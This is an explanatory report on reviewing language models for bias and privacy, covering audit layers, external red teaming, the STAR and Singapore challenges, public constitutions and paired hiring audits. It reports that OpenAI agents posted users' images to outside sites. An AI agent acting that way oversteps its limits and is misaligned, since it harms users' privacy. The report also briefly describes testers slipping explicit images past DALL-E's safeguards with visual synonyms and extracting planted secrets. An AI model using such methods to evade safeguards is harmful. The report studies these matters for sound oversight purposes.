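# Outside and multidisciplinary review of bias and privacy in language model development

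## What does review of a language model for bias and privacy involve?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system trained on a very large body of text to predict and produce text, then trained further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on LLMs. Reviewers check whether a model treats some groups of people worse than others (bias) and whether the model, or the company behind it, exposes facts about individuals (privacy). Both checks require more than technical knowledge. The definition of unlawful discrimination varies by country, and the harm from a disclosure depends on who learns of it, so developers also consult lawyers, social scientists, clinicians and the communities concerned.

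A model's developer is the company that trains it, and its deployer is the company that uses it in a product or a decision, such as an employer that screens job applications with it. These are often separate companies, and a fault the developer causes may become apparent only when the deployer uses the model.

### Where faults enter

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) divides a model's life into four stages: data collection, pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment, and deployment. Reviewers benefit from adding two more stages, testing before release and monitoring afterwards, because tests and logs have their own faults.

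The developer first gathers text from the web, licensed sources and its own users. The model may work less well for groups that seldom appear in that text. The text can also contain personal and secret material. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) report in *Position*, a paper on the range of privacy risks in language models, that the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages on which several developers train, held about 12,000 working passwords and access keys. Outsiders can seldom check for these problems themselves because, as *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) notes, most leading developers do not disclose where their training data came from.

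During pretraining, the model adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word in the training text well. It learns the text's stereotypes along with its grammar. It may also memorise passages, which someone can later get it to reproduce. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that can recover names and social security numbers in this way. Mireshghallah and Li think this danger is overstated for pretraining, because a passage usually has to recur in the data before a model memorises it. They see no significant risk for text that appeared fewer than four times.

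The stages after pretraining raise more concern. Developers train the model on smaller, chosen sets of data (fine-tuning) and on human judgements, where people compare answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. A smaller set that the model sees many times is easier to memorise, and it often includes text that users typed. Mireshghallah and Li cite work in which fine-tuning raised memorisation from a baseline of 0–5% to 60–75%. Well-intended training can also introduce bias. Mökander and colleagues warn that training a model to avoid toxic language may also suppress text by or about marginalised groups.

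Tests before release can miss important harms. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) observed that test sets rarely measure the real-world disparities that generated text causes, so a model may score well and still treat people unequally in use. Test systems can also leak user data. Mills reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, that OpenAI had found 53 instances in which its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had posted ChatGPT users' images to outside hosting sites.

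A deployer may use a model for a purpose for which nobody has checked it for bias. Product design also creates privacy faults. Mireshghallah and Li report that more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot, Grok, became publicly searchable after users pressed a share button.

Monitoring should catch what earlier checks missed, but a single check can miss a bias that appears only after an update or builds up slowly. Monitoring also requires records. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 policy documents from six American developers and found that all six appeared to keep some chat data indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks.

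### What counts as a biased outcome

Researchers distinguish two main kinds of harm: allocative harm, the unequal distribution of something of value, such as jobs or loans, and representational harm, the demeaning or stereotyped portrayal of a group. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) takes both terms from work by Barocas and colleagues in 2017 and gives image search as an example. A search for "doctor" that returns mostly men can affect what people believe about women and medicine, even though it doesn't take a job away from any particular woman.

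Many authors now add unequal quality of service, where a system works worse for some people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists it beside the other two. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* has a similar category, "capability fairness", which is met when performance is equal across groups or differs for a justifiable reason. Performance gaps are easier to measure than harm itself, but a gap on a test does not prove that anyone was harmed.

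The relationship between representational and allocative harm is less settled. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* claims that representational harm often comes before allocative harm and is damaging in its own right. *Reflections and New Directions* goes further and treats unequal allocation as a direct consequence of biased representation. That seems too strong, because a model that processes one group's dialect poorly could rank that group's members low without producing a stereotype about them.

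*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's behaviour, such as producing a sentence that demeans a group, from its effect on people. A test of a model's outputs records only the sentence, so testers need other evidence to argue what effect it has.

### Three privacy problems

Privacy researchers have studied personal data in training text more than any other problem. Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 papers on AI privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and 48.4% dealt with the leakage of training data. Removing personal details before training helps reduce this leakage, as does using a training method that limits how much the model can retain about any one person.

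Neither remedy does much to prevent inference. A model can infer where someone lives, their occupation or their ethnicity from ordinary conversation, even if no document in its training data stated the fact, so a reviewer who looks only for leaked training text will miss this problem. In April 2025, people uploaded photographs of dim bars and street corners to ChatGPT, and it often named the place correctly. Only 5.8% of the papers that Mireshghallah and Li counted concerned this kind of inference, partly because their count begins in 2016, years before models could do this from plain text.

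The remaining problem is more about what the company does with users' conversations than about the model. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that chatbot providers' policies now count transcripts, the model's answers and users' feedback as personal data that the provider collects, and that a detail such as a user's name can resurface long after the user typed it. King and colleagues concluded that all six developers they studied train on chats by default. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in the chatbot's interface because the company's written policies did not address this. Business customers' chats were generally excluded from training by default. Those policies date from 2025, but the consumer default has lasted. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reported in September 2026 that most major chatbots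 still train on consumer conversations unless the user opts out. James (2026), in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI among the tools that collect conversations to improve their responses.

Reuse also means that people read the chats. Google and OpenAI discuss human review in their policies, and King and colleagues cite news reports in which contract workers for Meta said they routinely saw identifiable information. Deleting a chat may not undo its use, since a model already trained on it can stay in service.

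### Kinds of review

An evaluation measures how a model behaves on a set of tasks, but does not have to define a good enough result. An audit checks a system or an organisation against a stated claim, standard or law and reports the finding. In red teaming, testers try to make the model produce output it shouldn't, such as a private address. A successful attempt proves that the fault exists, but gives little indication of how often ordinary users will encounter it. An impact assessment is a written analysis of whom a system could harm and what its makers or users are doing about it. A company can begin one before there is anything to test.

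People use these words loosely, especially "audit". The 2026 book *Auditing AI* defines an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system, but doesn't specify who carries it out. Diakopoulos (2026) quotes that definition in *Auditing AI Behavior* but adds that "evaluation" or "assurance" would be a better term when a product team checks its own work. Mökander and colleagues include independence in their definition. The difference matters because a company that announces an audit may mean only that its own engineers ran some tests.

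Audits also differ in how open-ended they are. A compliance audit checks a system against fixed rules, while a risk audit is a broader search for what could go wrong. Mökander and colleagues argue that compliance alone gives too little assurance for language models. When they wrote, the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, and one of their reasons was that standards did not yet exist. Their other reason, which has held up better, is that a model with so many possible uses does not fit any single sector's rules.

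### Who does the reviewing

Staff inside the company have the most access. They can examine the training data, question the engineers and ask for changes before release. But they depend on the people whose work they judge, and managers can ignore advice that threatens the business. An internal audit team that reports to the board is in a stronger position than a tester on the product team.

Companies also hire reviewers, including the large accounting and consulting firms. A contract can give these reviewers access under a confidentiality agreement, but the company chooses and pays them, and they may want to be hired again. How independent they are depends on the contract's terms.

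Other reviewers, including academics, journalists and campaign groups, work without an invitation from the company. They typically send a system many inputs, record the outputs and draw conclusions from the pattern. In *Opening AI's black box*, an interview with Scheffler (2026), Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and co-author of *Auditing AI*, describes AI audits in general as a way to understand a system "without direct access to the internals". The company cannot stop these reviewers from publishing by ending a contract. But they mostly begin after release because, as Diakopoulos points out, outsiders can take part earlier only if the company invites them or the law requires it.

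Mökander and colleagues favour audits by outsiders working with the developer's cooperation. They argue that internal audits carry too high a risk of collusion, and that outsiders lack the access and expertise they need without the developer's help. They concede that cooperation also raises doubts about independence.

### The three-layered approach

Mökander and colleagues propose dividing auditing into three layers. Their scheme covers bias and privacy along with other risks, such as misinformation and deliberate misuse.

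| Layer | What the auditor examines | Access the auditor needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The developer's procedures, records and division of responsibility | Documents, staff, facilities and information about training data | A full report to the company's leadership, usually confidential |
| Model | The model's abilities and limits, and its training data, before release | The model itself and its training data | An account of its limits for the developer and for firms that build on it |
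| Application | The purpose of a particular product and its effects on people, before and after launch | Often only inputs, outputs and public documents | Findings that should be public, at least in summary |

A hypothetical case shows why the layers of review depend on one another. A software firm uses another company's model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer buys it. The tool ranks people who took a career break for childcare below others with the same skills, so fewer women get interviews.

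A governance auditor at the developer would ask what text went into training the model, which uses the developer allows, and who is responsible for complaints about discrimination. The auditor may find that nobody considered the model's use in hiring. That finding is useful, but it does not show that any applicant has been harmed, and a developer with excellent records can still release a biased model.

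A model auditor could examine the training data and test whether the model associates careers with men, which may expose a root cause of bias. But the auditor does not know what instructions the software firm will write, whether it will remove names from CVs or how many applicants the employer will interview. Mökander and colleagues accept that it is hard to say anything meaningful about unjust discrimination from the model alone, because what counts as unjust depends on context and jurisdiction. The model could pass every test and the hiring tool could still be biased if the software firm has told it to reward unbroken employment.

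The application auditor can find the harm by submitting CVs that differ only in the career break and comparing the rankings. But the auditor cannot easily tell whether the model or the firm's instructions caused it. If the model did, the employer cannot fix the fault, and other products that use the same model may share it.

Application auditors should report their findings to the model's developer, who can retrain the model or warn other customers. The governance auditor should check that the developer has a procedure for receiving these reports and acting on them. Auditing applications is necessary because some faults appear only there, but it is not enough. The developer decides what data to train the model on, and correcting the effects of that decision one product at a time would be slow and incomplete.

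Privacy problems are spread across the layers in much the same way. A model auditor can test how easily training text can be extracted. Mökander and colleagues say that some inference of sensitive facts about users shows up only in the application. How long a developer stores conversations is mostly a matter for governance, because questioning the model won't reveal it.

The scheme provides for governance audits of developers but not of downstream firms, so in the hiring case nobody examines how the employer chose the tool or whether its recruiters ever overrule the ranking. Mökander and colleagues considered such audits for downstream firms but judged them too difficult, because so many scattered firms build on these models. They also left open who should conduct the audits, and they support the blueprint with lessons from auditing in other fields rather than a trial on a working model.

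## How are specialists from other fields brought into building and testing a model?

Health systems in the United States use commercial software to identify patients with complex needs who should get extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used program, which was not a language model. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The program predicted what a patient would cost, and because Black patients had less access to care, health systems had spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

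*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 paper on health data, points out that the program predicted costs equally well for both groups, so an ordinary accuracy check would have missed the fault. To find it, a reviewer had to know that medical spending in the United States depends on access to treatment as well as on illness. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests that data scientists may not have realised how far unequal access would distort a cost measure, that compliance staff may not have known how to test for disparities, and that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect past undertreatment. This is a plausible guess made afterwards, and it suggests that no single profession would have been enough.

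Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen a system's objective may simply certify an unequal policy. Language model developers mostly bring in outside specialists after that point, to test a model that already exists.

### Staff and contracted experts

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI divides the work between its own staff and outside testers. Staff usually decide which risks to test first, because they see the early results and know what the new model is supposed to do. Internal testers also do the work where trade secrets or legal limits make it impractical to use outsiders.

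OpenAI has used external testers since it launched DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022. These testers can be academic groups, specialist firms, or individuals who have experience attacking systems or know a field such as law or medicine. The mix of testers depends on the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own, while bias in how images portray people mattered more for DALL-E 3. The company's list of possible test areas includes bias in hiring, education and credit decisions. The list's only question about privacy is whether the model can produce private information or help someone find it.

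The stage of access affects what testers can find. Testing a version without safeguards reveals the model's underlying tendencies, but the findings may be out of date by launch. Testing a version close to the final product shows more accurately what users will encounter, but leaves less time for changes. After launch, testers can examine the complete system, but users are already exposed to its faults. OpenAI chooses the version, except where a law gives testers a right of access.

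Testers record each prompt and response, the type of problem, how serious they think it is, and often why. OpenAI's staff then decide whether the response breaks a policy and, if no policy applies, whether to write one. They also turn some findings into automated tests they can repeat on later models. For example, the testers of GPT-4o's speech feature had a wide range of voices and accents, and OpenAI used their recordings to check whether the model performed equally well for all of them.

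Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support for testers, who must think like attackers and read harmful material. They consider these measures especially important for testers from marginalised groups, but give no pay rates. They also acknowledge that early access can give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

The public learns about this work mainly through system cards, which developers publish to describe a model and its testing. OpenAI reported red teaming in its cards for GPT-4, DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and o1, among others. Ahmad and colleagues say a developer might disclose which versions it tested, the topics, the testers' backgrounds and some examples that influenced its decisions. The examples are the most useful for judging an outside expert's influence. If a card lists "bias and fairness" as a topic and a sociologist among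 the testers, readers still can't tell whether the sociologist's findings changed the model.

### Does it matter who the testers are?

*STAR*, a Google DeepMind study (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), recruited 313 people in the United States to attack a Google model and judge its answers. Participants earned at least the local living wage and were paid by the hour, so they had no reason to rush. They produced 8,360 conversations in January 2024.

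A computer generated each attacker's instructions by combining up to five elements, including the rule to break, how hard to push and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target. Members of the targeted group made half of these attacks. Two raters then scored each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their scores. If their ratings differed by two points or more, a third person read both explanations and rated the conversation too.

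The raters normally belonged to the targeted group. The researchers also gave some conversations to raters outside it to find out whether membership mattered.

| Outcome | Members of the targeted group | Other people | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters judged that the model broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Raters judged that the model broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
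| Attackers got the model to break the rule they were targeting | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two sets of people did not differ. Only the hate speech gap is clearly larger than chance would explain. For the two rules together, the figures in Weidinger and colleagues' tables are 45% and 39%. One sentence in their text gives the second figure as 30%, which doesn't match the tables.

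Group membership affected how people judged the answers. Raters from the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Raters from outside the group were more likely to excuse an answer because it contained a disclaimer, though they also seemed more likely to object when the model didn't challenge a user's offensive remark. There is no good evidence that group membership made people better attackers, although the researchers had expected attackers to know the stereotypes about their own group best.

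A higher rate of objections does not prove the objections were right. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark is about are better entitled to judge it. This is a moral argument, and counting objections can't settle it. The instructions may also explain part of the gap, because matched raters read that people in the affected group were best placed to assess the harm, which could have encouraged them to find harm.

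*STAR* builds on earlier studies that found race, gender and region influenced people's judgements of offensive content. A majority vote can hide such differences, particularly if most raters come from one group. In the earlier exercises that Weidinger and colleagues reviewed, most testers were white, heterosexual and without disabilities. Overall agreement among *STAR*'s raters was 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but identity does not explain all of the disagreement. Some disputes were about the instructions, such as whether a fictional story containing a stereotype "promotes" it. Clearer instructions could resolve those disputes, but not disagreements rooted in experience.

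Instructions also affect which faults testers look for. Weidinger and colleagues sampled just under 4,000 conversations each from *STAR*, from an earlier Anthropic exercise, and from a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, then used software to group them by content. One group, on gender and race bias, contained 1,013 conversations from *STAR* and 45 from DEF CON. Another, on personal and financial data, contained 7 from *STAR* and 494 from DEF CON. Much of this difference arose because testers in *STAR* had instructions to test for bias. Still, a developer could run a large and careful exercise on bias and learn almost nothing about privacy.

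### Testing across languages and cultures

All of *STAR*'s participants lived in the United States and worked in English. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises tests of AI systems, tried to fill that gap. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how 54 specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, tested four models in person in November 2024. Another 308 people took part online the following month.

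The specialists influenced the exercise before testing began. At workshops in October, the organisers gave them nine categories of bias adapted from BBQ, a US-focused set of test questions about stereotypes, and asked which mattered most in their countries. The Indian participants added caste, and the South Koreans added physical appearance, which BBQ covers but the organisers' list did not. In Vietnam, participants reported that age bias mostly works against the young, because people associate age with wisdom. A test that covered only prejudice against older people would miss this.

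Participants posed as ordinary users and avoided hacking techniques. They still got 1,335 answers from the models that trained annotators accepted as biased, 86.1% of them with a single prompt. When a participant wrote in Hindi that a neighbour cooked smelly food and asked which part of India she came from, one model answered Uttar Pradesh. Prompts in regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted cases.

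That last figure suggests that safeguards work less well outside English, but it is weak evidence. It is a share of the successful attempts to provoke a model, and calculating a failure rate would require the total number of attempts in each language. Participants may also have been better at provoking a model in their own language. IMDA acknowledges that some prompts forced the model to choose between two groups, in which case it may have picked whichever was named first.

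The annotators accepted only about 60% of the answers that participants had flagged, both in person and online. Success rates varied widely between countries, and some annotators disliked having to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful". Local knowledge helped participants find faults, but it also gave grounds for rejecting some of their flags. In one disputed case, a man from Bihar was looking for a partner and the model suggested cities in Bihar. The participant flagged this as regional bias, but many Indians look for a partner from their own region.

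In January 2026 IMDA ran a second challenge, this time on data leakage. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) says that more than 80 people from 14 countries, including linguists and sociologists as well as security specialists, tried to extract hidden phrases from seven simulated applications. Partner institutes nominated the testers, and the highest scorers received token prizes. Three of the four types of attack succeeded more often in regional languages than in English. The fourth, which exploited social norms such as deference to authority, succeeded more often in English (37.6% against 26.3%). Because the secrets were planted, the results show how well an application protects information it has been told to keep confidential, but not whether a model has memorised facts about real people.

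### Public input into a model's principles

Testers judge a model against rules that someone else has written. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried letting members of the public write the rules. The two organizations used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares possible answers against a list of principles (its constitution) and learns to prefer those that fit.

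For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the company's tools could not track. The researchers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because an earlier trial without that filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, an online discussion platform, to submit 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals.

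The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training on principles could not satisfy, which left 275. To choose among these, they divided participants into two groups according to how they had voted and gave each statement a score:

Score = (probability that a member of group A agrees) × (probability that a member of group B agrees)

A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, so it would have narrowly missed the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers chose this cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as training instructions.

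The two constitutions shared roughly half their ideas. The public constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each, keeping everything else the same. On BBQ, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, and the drop was comparatively large for disability. The two models performed about equally well in mathematics and language.

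This is good evidence that changing the principles changed the model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that public participation reduces bias, since a small group of experts might have achieved the same result by writing more principles about impartiality. The experiment also didn't measure whether the model followed any particular principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for models trained that way. The public also had no say in how to resolve conflicts between principles, because the researchers left that to the model.

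*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that a collective constitution is a form of majority rule. Huang and colleagues designed the scoring to prevent this by requiring a statement to have support from both groups. But the groups are based on how people voted, and a minority can be spread across both. Suppose 5% of each group are disabled people who all oppose a statement that everyone else supports. The statement scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and easily passes. The method protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough issues to form a group of their own.

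### Specialists with a share in the decisions

BigScience gave outside specialists much more influence. This research collaboration began in 2021 and built BLOOM, a multilingual language model, on a French public supercomputer. According to *BLOOM* (2022), more than 1,200 people registered. In *BigScience* (2022), Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues traced contributions from 308 people living in 38 countries.

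The organisers approached universities, national libraries and advocacy groups while the project's goals were still open. They wanted to avoid "helicopter research", in which a well-funded institution collects material from a community and keeps control of the results. Participants eventually formed 30 working groups on subjects including data governance, evaluation, ethics and law. Thirty legal scholars spent a week examining the rules that applied in different countries, and participants jointly wrote an ethical charter. The project was supposed to address the concerns of everyone directly affected by a decision, and everyone with relevant expertise, before going ahead with it.

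The schedule limited this influence, and the specialists had less time than they needed even though the project had no commercial product to launch. Ideally the project would have settled how to govern its data before collecting any, but the supercomputer was available only for a fixed period. The groups therefore had to do much of this work in parallel, and Akiki and colleagues admit that this succeeded only in part. It was also hard to hold live meetings across every continent, and many people joined the discussion of the charter only once a draft existed.

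### Expert councils and the question of power

Some companies appoint standing councils of experts. In October 2025, OpenAI announced one on well-being, with members from psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. The council's remit does not cover bias or privacy, but its dealings with OpenAI are an unusually clear example of what happens when advisers and a company disagree.

OpenAI planned an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, says that the company's council of wellbeing advisors unanimously opposed the plan. OpenAI then postponed the launch indefinitely, while saying that the feature was still coming. The council's opposition may have contributed to the delay, but another reason was that OpenAI's age-detection system was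 classifying about 12% of minors as adults.

Critics regard this kind of consultation as cosmetic, because the company chooses the advisers, sets the questions and can ignore the answers. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to establish who defined the problem a system is meant to solve, who controls the system, who benefits from it and who can contest its decisions. They also want affected communities to be able to influence its objectives before deployment. In the health-care case, a panel of patients who could comment only on the finished program would have had little chance to question its use of cost.

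When OpenAI announced the council, it said, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". A reasonable argument for this is that letting advisers make binding decisions would make it harder to hold the company to account, and advisers can disagree among themselves. Developers can also point to products that changed because of outside advice. Ahmad and colleagues report that external testers found a way to get sexually explicit images past DALL-E's safeguards with visual synonyms, and that OpenAI strengthened those safeguards before releasing the system.

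Such examples are enough to reject the claim that consultation is only for show, but in each case the company agreed that there was a fault and could fix it without giving up too much. They are weak evidence of what happens when a finding could delay or stop a launch, and OpenAI has released at least one model despite expert testers' misgivings. Ahmad and colleagues themselves say that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks it uncovers. For bias, an outside body could decide before testing begins how large a gap between groups would delay a release. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but it could no longer choose the standard after seeing the results.

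## How is bias in a language model measured?

A reviewer has to choose what to measure before deciding how large a gap between groups should delay a release. Suppose an employer uses a model to choose which job applicants to interview. The reviewer could compare groups by the percentage of applicants the model selects, how often it makes mistakes, or how reliable its decisions are. Researchers have turned these comparisons into formal criteria, and a model usually cannot meet all of them at once.

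### Fairness criteria and why they conflict

In the formulas below, P(x | y) means the probability of x among people for whom y is true, and A and B are two groups of applicants.

Equal selection rates, or statistical parity, means that the same percentage of each group gets an interview:

P(selected | A) = P(selected | B)

Equal error rates means that unqualified people are equally likely to get through by mistake in both groups, and that qualified people are equally likely to miss out:

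P(selected | unqualified, A) = P(selected | unqualified, B)

P(rejected | qualified, A) = P(rejected | qualified, B)

Calibration concerns scores. If a model gives someone a score of 0.7, there should be a 70% chance that the person is qualified, whichever group they belong to:

P(qualified | score s, A) = P(qualified | score s, B) = s

For a tool that only answers yes or no, the nearest equivalent is that each answer is equally reliable for both groups.

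The conflict appears when the groups have different base rates, meaning that one group has a larger share of qualified applicants. In this invented example, the tool selects 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified applicants in each group, so its error rates are the same for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified and selected | 48 | 24 |
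| Unqualified and selected | 4 | 7 |
| Total selected | 52 | 31 |
| Qualified, as a percentage of those selected | 92% | 77% |

The tool selects 52% of group A and 31% of group B, and its "yes" is less reliable for group B. To equalise the selection rates, the employer could interview 21 more people from group B. But only six of the remaining people in group B are qualified, so at least 15 of the 21 would be unqualified. The employer would then be interviewing at least 22 of group B's 70 unqualified applicants (31%), compared with 10% of group A's.

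Different numbers would not remove the problem. If b is the base rate, t the percentage of qualified people selected and f the percentage of unqualified people selected, then:

Selection rate = b × t + (1 − b) × f

Reliability of a "yes" = (b × t) ÷ selection rate

When t and f are the same for both groups but b differs, the results differ too. A tool that never made a mistake would be an exception, with equal error rates and equally reliable answers, but it would still select 60 people from one group and 30 from the other. A lottery would equalise selection and error rates, but its winners from group A would more often be qualified. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) shows that equal average scores are also incompatible with calibration when base rates differ, because calibrated scores in each group must average to that group's base rate.

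Choosing a criterion is therefore a legal and moral decision as well as a technical one. Selection rates are the easiest to calculate, and US hiring audits usually start by comparing them using the impact ratio. The other criteria require knowing who is qualified, but an employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them. Records of past outcomes can also be biased, as they were in the health program that used medical spending to measure illness.

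### How a paired test works

Selection rates alone can't show whether a gap between groups comes from the model or from differences between the applicants. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants if only a 5 counted as a pass, but less often if a 4 was enough. The sample was too small for precise estimates, and the groups may have differed in experience.

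Paired tests avoid the problem by comparing each application with a copy of itself. Social scientists have used them for decades to study human employers, and the procedure for a language model is much the same:

1. Collect résumés and remove names, pronouns and other signs of group membership.
2. Make two copies of each résumé and put a different name on each, such as one common among Black Americans and one common among White Americans.
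3. Give the model both copies in separate requests with identical instructions.
4. Count the pairs in which the two copies received different decisions.
5. Check whether those differences favour one group more than chance would explain.

Suppose a model screens 1,000 résumés twice, once under name A and once under name B. Both copies get the same decision in 910 cases. In 60 cases only the copy with name A passes, and in 30 only the copy with name B does. The gap in pass rates is (60 − 30) ÷ 1,000, or 3 percentage points.

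If the names made no systematic difference, the 90 split decisions should divide about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from this:

z = (60 − 30) ÷ √(60 + 30) ≈ 3.2

A z that far from zero would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand tests. z depends on the number of split decisions as well as the gap. If 300 résumés had passed only under name A and 270 only under name B, the gap would still be 3 points, but z would be about 1.3, which could easily occur by chance.

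Names are an imperfect signal of race and gender because they also suggest class, age and nationality. Auditors reduce this problem by using many names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), for example, uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. To check that the signal works, Gaebler and colleagues asked the models to state each invented applicant's race and gender, and in most cases more than 90% of the answers matched the intended ones.

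### Hiring audits with conflicting results

Gaebler and colleagues, including Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School, made eight versions of each application and tested eight models. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White applicants. A later version of the study covered 11 models. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes the differences as often just a few percentage points.

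In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used a design from field experiments on American employers. They tested 14 models on 24,024 Black–White pairs each, asking each model to answer yes or no to a phone interview. They also tested 13 of the models on 48,048 male–female pairs. The table gives six of their results. A positive gap favours White or male names, and an asterisk marks a gap that chance is unlikely to explain.

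| Model | Race gap (points) | Only White name passed | Only Black name passed | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12* | 953 | 443 | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | 1,099 | 1,183 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61* | 381 | 527 | −1.85* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01* | 1,460 | 2,183 | −0.84* |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.68* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | +0.11 |

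Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models. GPT-3.5 favoured White and male applicants, while every model from 2024 onwards favoured Black and female applicants or showed no clear gap. They suggest that developers' later training overcorrected for a bias in the original training text. That may be right, but they tested only one model from 2023. Gaebler and colleagues tested an early 2024 version of GPT-3.5 and found that it favoured women and minorities. The results may differ because OpenAI changed the model in between or because the tasks were different. Gaebler and colleagues supplied full résumés and interview transcripts for teaching jobs, while Gao and colleagues used short profiles for entry-level jobs.

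The table also shows why an average can mislead. GPT-oss-120b changed its decision in nearly 12% of pairs when the name changed, but those changes mostly cancelled out, leaving almost no race gap. Some of them may be random, because models can answer the same request differently even on their most predictable setting. An auditor can estimate this randomness by submitting the same résumés twice.

The direction of bias can also change when the same model performs a different task. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary, under two sets of instructions. The male versions received higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and instructions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. GPT-4o-mini, which favoured women for interviews in Gao and colleagues' test, estimated $899 more for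 men when it acted as an ordinary recruiter. An audit of interviews alone would have missed this disadvantage to women.

But the male and female versions in that study differed in wording as well as in name and pronouns, with words such as "decisive" in the men's résumés and "empathetic" in the women's. Keita and colleagues also ran a smaller test of 300 résumés in which both versions had the same wording. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where they could detect this effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

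Other audits also produced conflicting results. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites Rozado's test of 22 models across 70 professions, in which nearly all the models favoured women. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an audit in which software that searches for résumés resembling a job description favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons. For India, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports one study in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, and another in which changing the caste, gender or region suggested by a name had no significant effect on how models judged interview transcripts.

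The most recent models in these audits showed little bias based on names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to two Chinese models (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three American ones (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra). The requests covered hiring, lending and medical triage, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Across the five models combined, the gap in shortlisting for jobs was 0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error was small enough to rule out a gap of one point.

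A test can also find nothing because it is too insensitive. Vohra and Ravikiran checked for this by planting disparities of known size in the data. Their method reliably detected the larger ones but not those as small as the effects in dispute. For hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty of the size an earlier study had reported, but they could not do so for lending or triage. They also used just 12 basic profiles in each field.

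### How the set-up changes the result

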